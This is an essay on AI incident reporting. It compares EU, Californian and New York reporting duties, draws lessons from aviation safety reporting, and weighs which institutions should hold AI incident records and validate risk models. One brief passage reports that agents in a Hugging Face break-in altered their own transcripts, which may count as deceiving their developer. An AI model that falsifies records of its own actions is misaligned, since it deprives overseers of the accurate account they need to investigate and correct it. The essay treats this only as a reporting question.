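| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
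| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | The same definition as in California | 72 hours | New York State | A yearly report |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, which reproduces the legal text. But amendments that came into force six days earlier, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

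The amendments don't change Article 73's own date or specify how the delay affects it. But the reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until the law classifies some systems as high-risk. The first compulsory reports therefore probably won't arrive before December 2027.

Even then, the reports will leave out many older systems. For the most part, the Act will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new dates. A CV-screening tool that went on sale in 2026 and never changed could discriminate against applicants in 2029 without triggering a report. As companies replace their old tools, the number of reports will rise even if the new ones are no more harmful. Medical devices have their own reporting law, so Article 73 requires their makers to report only violations of fundamental rights. An analyst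 counting deaths will have to combine several sets of records.

Under Article 73, a provider must investigate the incident, and it can't alter the system in a way that might affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. The European Commission has drafted a reporting template and guidance and aims to align them with the OECD's reporting framework.

The delay doesn't affect the separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer then sends an update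 every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

These reports should cover the timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Signatories also have to look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them. These requirements are closer to what a risk modeller needs than anything in the American laws, although they don't include exposure. The Code is voluntary and Meta declined to sign it, but Meta still has the basic duty to report.

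California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer's report under it can be short, giving the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain-language description and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal summary on Mondaq. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced the 72-hour deadline and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

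All these duties concern severe events, which are the hardest to learn from by counting. The fictitious phishing company could lose millions of dollars a year without triggering any of them. Even a dramatic event may fall outside the American definition. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it would qualify only under the clause on models that deceive their developer. Some agents altered their own transcripts, but lawyers could dispute whether that is enough.

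Dixon and Frase propose capturing more incidents by combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and reports from the public. They recommend one framework with minimum requirements that each agency can adapt. More reports also mean more work for the people who read them. Sidhu and colleagues add that researchers have done little to work out how people without technical knowledge could file useful reports.

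### Whether risk modellers would see the reports

Most of this information would go to governments and stay there. European authorities have to protect trade secrets, and Article 73 gives outside researchers no right to read the reports. National authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission immediately, so a central collection should at least exist. The amendments allow the AI Office to appoint independent experts to help it monitor the systems it supervises. A risk modeller appointed as an expert could get access, but the AI Office may use what it collects through its supervisory powers only for the purposes of the Act.

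California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Outsiders will get an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Because only a few companies develop frontier models, almost any detail about an incident could reveal which company it came from, so the summary may have to be very general.

Suppose California reports six critical safety incidents in a year and New York reports five. Because the laws share a definition and cover many of the same companies, some incidents may be counted in both states. There could be anywhere from six to eleven different incidents, and readers couldn't tell how many from two anonymous totals. The states could fix this with little effort by giving each incident a common number that doesn't identify the company, then publishing how many incidents were on both lists.

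### How aviation gets people to report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report dangerous situations. Many were reluctant, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

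Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin attendants send NASA reports with their name and phone number on a detachable strip. Analysts read each report, call the reporter if they need more information, and combine it with any other reports of the same event. They then remove the identifying details and return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing. The FAA pays for the system but sees only the anonymous reports, many of which NASA adds to a public database.

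Pilots also have an incentive to report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received well over a million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

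The incentive makes the data richer but also distorts it. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude knows that a controller may have noticed, so filing a report is an easy way for pilots to protect themselves. A mechanic who notices a confusing manual has less to gain from reporting it. If controllers start catching more altitude errors, pilots may file more reports even though they make no more errors. This is partly why NASA warns that its reports can't show how common a problem is. If the reports are accurate, they do give a minimum number of occurrences.

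Anonymity also makes capture-recapture harder, because the method requires knowing which events appear on both lists. NASA's staff could match an ASRS report with an airline's own record before they remove the names, flight number and exact date, but an outside researcher couldn't do it afterwards.

In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues report that participants wanted a similar channel for AI, run by a trusted third party outside both government and industry. This would differ slightly from the aviation system, because NASA is a government agency, but the important point is that NASA neither regulates airlines nor competes with them.

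An AI reporting channel would need to offer different protection from an aviation one. A pilot who makes a mistake fears losing a licence, which a regulator can promise not to take away. An engineer at an AI company has no licence and is more likely to fear being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, which a regulator's promise not to impose a fine would not prevent. The engineer needs whistleblower protection, which SB 53 gives to some employees who work on severe risks. In a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety rules recommended a dedicated whistleblower channel at the AI Office, along with more money and staff.

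### What an accident investigator adds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not ASRS, investigates crashes. This separate US agency can demand documents and testimony but can't fine anyone or write regulations. It determines a crash's probable cause and recommends changes, which the FAA and the industry may reject. Its experts work alongside specialists from the airline and the manufacturer, who know the aircraft best, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. US law also bars people who sue for damages from using the board's accident reports as evidence, so companies have less to lose by cooperating.

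An AI board with these powers could have gone to OpenAI uninvited, obtained the full set of transcripts and decided for itself which excerpts to publish. Dixon and Frase recommend such an independent agency for significant AI incidents, but it would be expensive. The NTSB has about 400 staff. It can also draw on decades of experience with similar aircraft, while an AI investigator might never see the same model twice.

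The NTSB also has a nearly complete count of accidents, which ASRS can't provide, because operators must notify the NTSB of every accident. Dividing that count by the FAA's estimate of hours flown gives an accident rate. American aviation therefore needs three bodies for a full picture: NASA collects reports of near misses, the NTSB explains and counts accidents, and the FAA measures exposure. Plans for AI reporting usually include the first two tasks but omit measuring exposure.

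### Seven possible record keepers

No existing organisation has everything a good AI record keeper would need. The ratings below are rough judgements about each type of organisation:

| | Access to data | Power to compel | Independence | Confidentiality | Funding | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators | Good, once a law applies | Yes | From companies, less from politics | Strong | Public | Their own territory |
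| Government AI institutes | Some, by agreement | Usually none | Exposed to changes of government | Strong, including for state secrets | Public | National, with foreign partners |
| Industry centre | Good on members' threats | None | Low | Strong among members | Often fees | Wherever members operate |
| Confidential channel | Accounts from insiders | None | High, if no regulator runs it | Its main purpose | Probably public | Usually one country |
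| Non-profit databases | Public sources | None | High, if donors don't interfere | Limited | Donations and volunteers | Worldwide but uneven |
| OECD | News and government contributions | None | Answers to its members | Limited | Governments | Broad, without China |
| Insurers | Claims | Through contracts | A financial interest in the results | Strong | Premiums | Wherever they sell policies |

Of the candidates, only a regulator can compel companies to show their logs. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office will be able to enter a company's premises, copy its records and order it to preserve data for the systems it supervises. The fine for refusing an inspection can reach 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day. Regulators can also require companies to report exposure, such as miles driven. Abraham and colleagues could compare press reports with actual collisions and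 miles only because California requires self-driving companies to disclose both. But people tend to tell a regulator only what the law requires, especially if saying more could lead to a fine.

Government AI institutes may be better at judging risk models than at gathering incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models and employ people who understand them. They can also handle classified information about attackers, which a university team would rarely see. But developers mostly give them access voluntarily, and the institutes' priorities can change with the government's. In 2025, both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

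An industry centre could spread warnings fastest. American banks have exchanged information about cyberattacks since 1999 through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. A bank that sees a new kind of attack can warn the others within hours without being publicly identified. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI version led by the Department of Homeland Security. In their mid-2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues still described such a centre as a need rather than something companies could already join.

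In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced a smaller industry arrangement, in which its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other. This could help a developer block an attacker that another developer has just banned. It helps outside risk modellers much less, because the members decide what to share and don't have to publish it. They also would not be eager to collect evidence that their products cause more harm than people think.

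Non-profits could also maintain the records. Anyone can read the AI Incident Database, suggest an incident or point out a mistake, and a government can't easily stop it from recording an embarrassing case. According to Dixon and Frase, the Responsible AI Collaborative edits the database, and UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation, sponsors it. AIAAIC published its cases in a live Google spreadsheet. Both databases cost far less than a regulator, but neither can force a company to hand over its logs. The classification work may also go unfinished if a sponsor loses interest.

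The OECD is well placed to maintain shared definitions because its 38 member countries already negotiate common statistics on subjects such as trade and tax. If the Commission succeeds in aligning its template with the OECD's framework, European reports could be easier to compare with those from Japan or Canada. But the OECD can't force a company to report, and China isn't a member. In September 2026, the United States announced a separate channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help the two governments respond to an emergency, but it would give modellers data only if both agreed to release some.

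Insurers have a reason to care about accuracy because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Customers must report an incident and document the loss to be compensated, so claims provide better figures than press reports do. But insurers see only the losses they cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If many insurers adopt them, claims could fall while losses rise. Insurers also compete on their data, so they would probably share it only if they were paid or legally required to.

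Some of these candidates already depend on each other, and they could work together. For example, insurers could supply loss figures while a regulator requires AI companies to report how much people use their systems. It is harder to decide what each organisation should be trusted with.

### What the workshop proposed

The 22 experts in AI, security and risk at the 2026 workshop agreed that an organisation shouldn't audit a risk model it helped a company build. Such an auditor would have to criticise its own work and might lose a customer by doing so. Some participants thought that AI developers should produce the first version of each risk model, since they know their systems best, and that outside evaluators should then challenge or extend it with independent information.

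Separate organisations aren't enough if the developer can choose its auditor. A developer with five auditors to choose from will be tempted to hire the most lenient, which gives the other four a reason to become more lenient too. The workshop paper therefore lists random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research. Under random assignment, however, a company may get an auditor who needs weeks to learn about its systems.

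Participants also favoured tiered disclosure, in which different people see different amounts of detail. In the phishing network, the public might see the variables and arrows, while a trusted technical body also sees the probabilities and the incident records behind them. The structure is often more useful to other modellers than the exact numbers, which may be specific to one company and more helpful to an attacker. But readers who see only the structure can't tell whether the model predicts well, so the public has to rely on a trusted group to check the probabilities and records.

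A third proposal is a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who disclose a risk in good faith. Without it, a company that discovers a serious flaw has a reason not to investigate or write anything down until it has a fix. But if the protection is too broad, a company could escape responsibility for reckless behaviour by reporting it first. The aviation rules suggest a reasonable limit, because they protect prompt reports of accidental violations but not of deliberate ones. An AI version could protect reporting while still letting victims sue for the harm using evidence from other sources.

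Finally, participants were interested in a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which brings together results from many independent climate models. An AI panel could compare several risk models, explain why they disagree and give governments one place to look. According to the workshop paper, though, governments that prefer lower estimates can put pressure on a panel that works by consensus, and the IPCC's outputs have historically understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of model projections.

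AI companies would have similar reasons to want low estimates, as would governments competing to lead in AI. A smaller expert panel could work faster and might resist this pressure better, but it might struggle to get confidential data or to persuade countries that had no part in its work. The panel could partly protect its findings from pressure by publishing the full range of estimates and any dissenting views. A government would then have to remove an inconvenient model openly instead of weakening a sentence in the summary.

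### Three jobs and the price of separating them

Maintaining a taxonomy, holding incident records and validating risk models require different strengths, so one institution may not be able to do all three well. A taxonomy needs wide agreement and should be open to everyone. Whoever holds the incident records needs secure storage and access to companies. Validation requires statistical skill and independence from anyone who would benefit from a particular result.

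Other areas of AI governance already divide this kind of work among several groups. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) assigns laws to governments, standards to standards organisations, testing tools to researchers and industry, and certification to developers and auditors. With the work divided this way, somebody has to make sure that the law, the standard and the test concern the same thing.

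| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One institution does all three jobs | Little delay or duplication | It can hide its own mistakes, and one budget cut can stop everything |
| One keeps the taxonomy and records, another validates | Categories fit the available evidence | The record keeper may avoid categories that are hard to collect, and validators need access to private data |
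| One keeps the records and validates, another keeps the taxonomy | Confidential data can stay in one place | Nobody outside can easily check whether the test was fair |
| One keeps the taxonomy and validates, another keeps the records | Tests use consistent definitions | It could change a definition in a way that makes a favoured risk model look better |
| Three institutions do one job each | Each can check the others | More agreements to negotiate, more recoding and slower tests |

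Some of this work is easy to estimate. Suppose the taxonomy body splits "fraud" into three categories and the record keeper has to recheck 1,800 incidents. At 20 minutes each, that takes 600 hours, or about four months for one full-time employee. A separate taxonomy body might overlook this work when it approves the change, since another organisation has to do it. It should therefore change the main categories rarely and publish instructions for converting old categories to new ones.

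Separate institutions can still depend on a single funder. The US government pays MITRE, a non-profit, to run the CVE catalogue of software flaws. In April 2025, the government extended the contract within a day of its expiry. Companies around the world use CVE numbers to refer to the same flaw, so even a short interruption could have caused confusion well beyond the United States. A shared AI taxonomy would be safer with several funders and a public copy that another organisation could take over.

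Getting access to private records is harder, but validators don't always need to see them. A modeller could send the record keeper dated predictions, such as the number of AI-enabled break-ins at hospitals in the next six months. The record keeper would compare them with the confidential incidents and return only a score.

Each team would need a limit on how many versions it could submit, so that it couldn't publish only the best of many. An independent auditor would also need to check a random sample of the records periodically. For the most sensitive harms, such as biological attacks, the sample might have to go to a government institute whose staff have security clearances.

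It seems best for an open international body such as the OECD to maintain the taxonomy and for regulators to hold the compulsory records. Independent groups could then validate the risk models through a scoring system like this one. The non-profit databases would still be needed for incidents that no law covers, as would a confidential channel for warnings that companies ignore. This arrangement would cost more than a single agency and take longer to set up. But if one agency defined the categories, held the evidence and graded the results, everyone else would have to trust it on all three.
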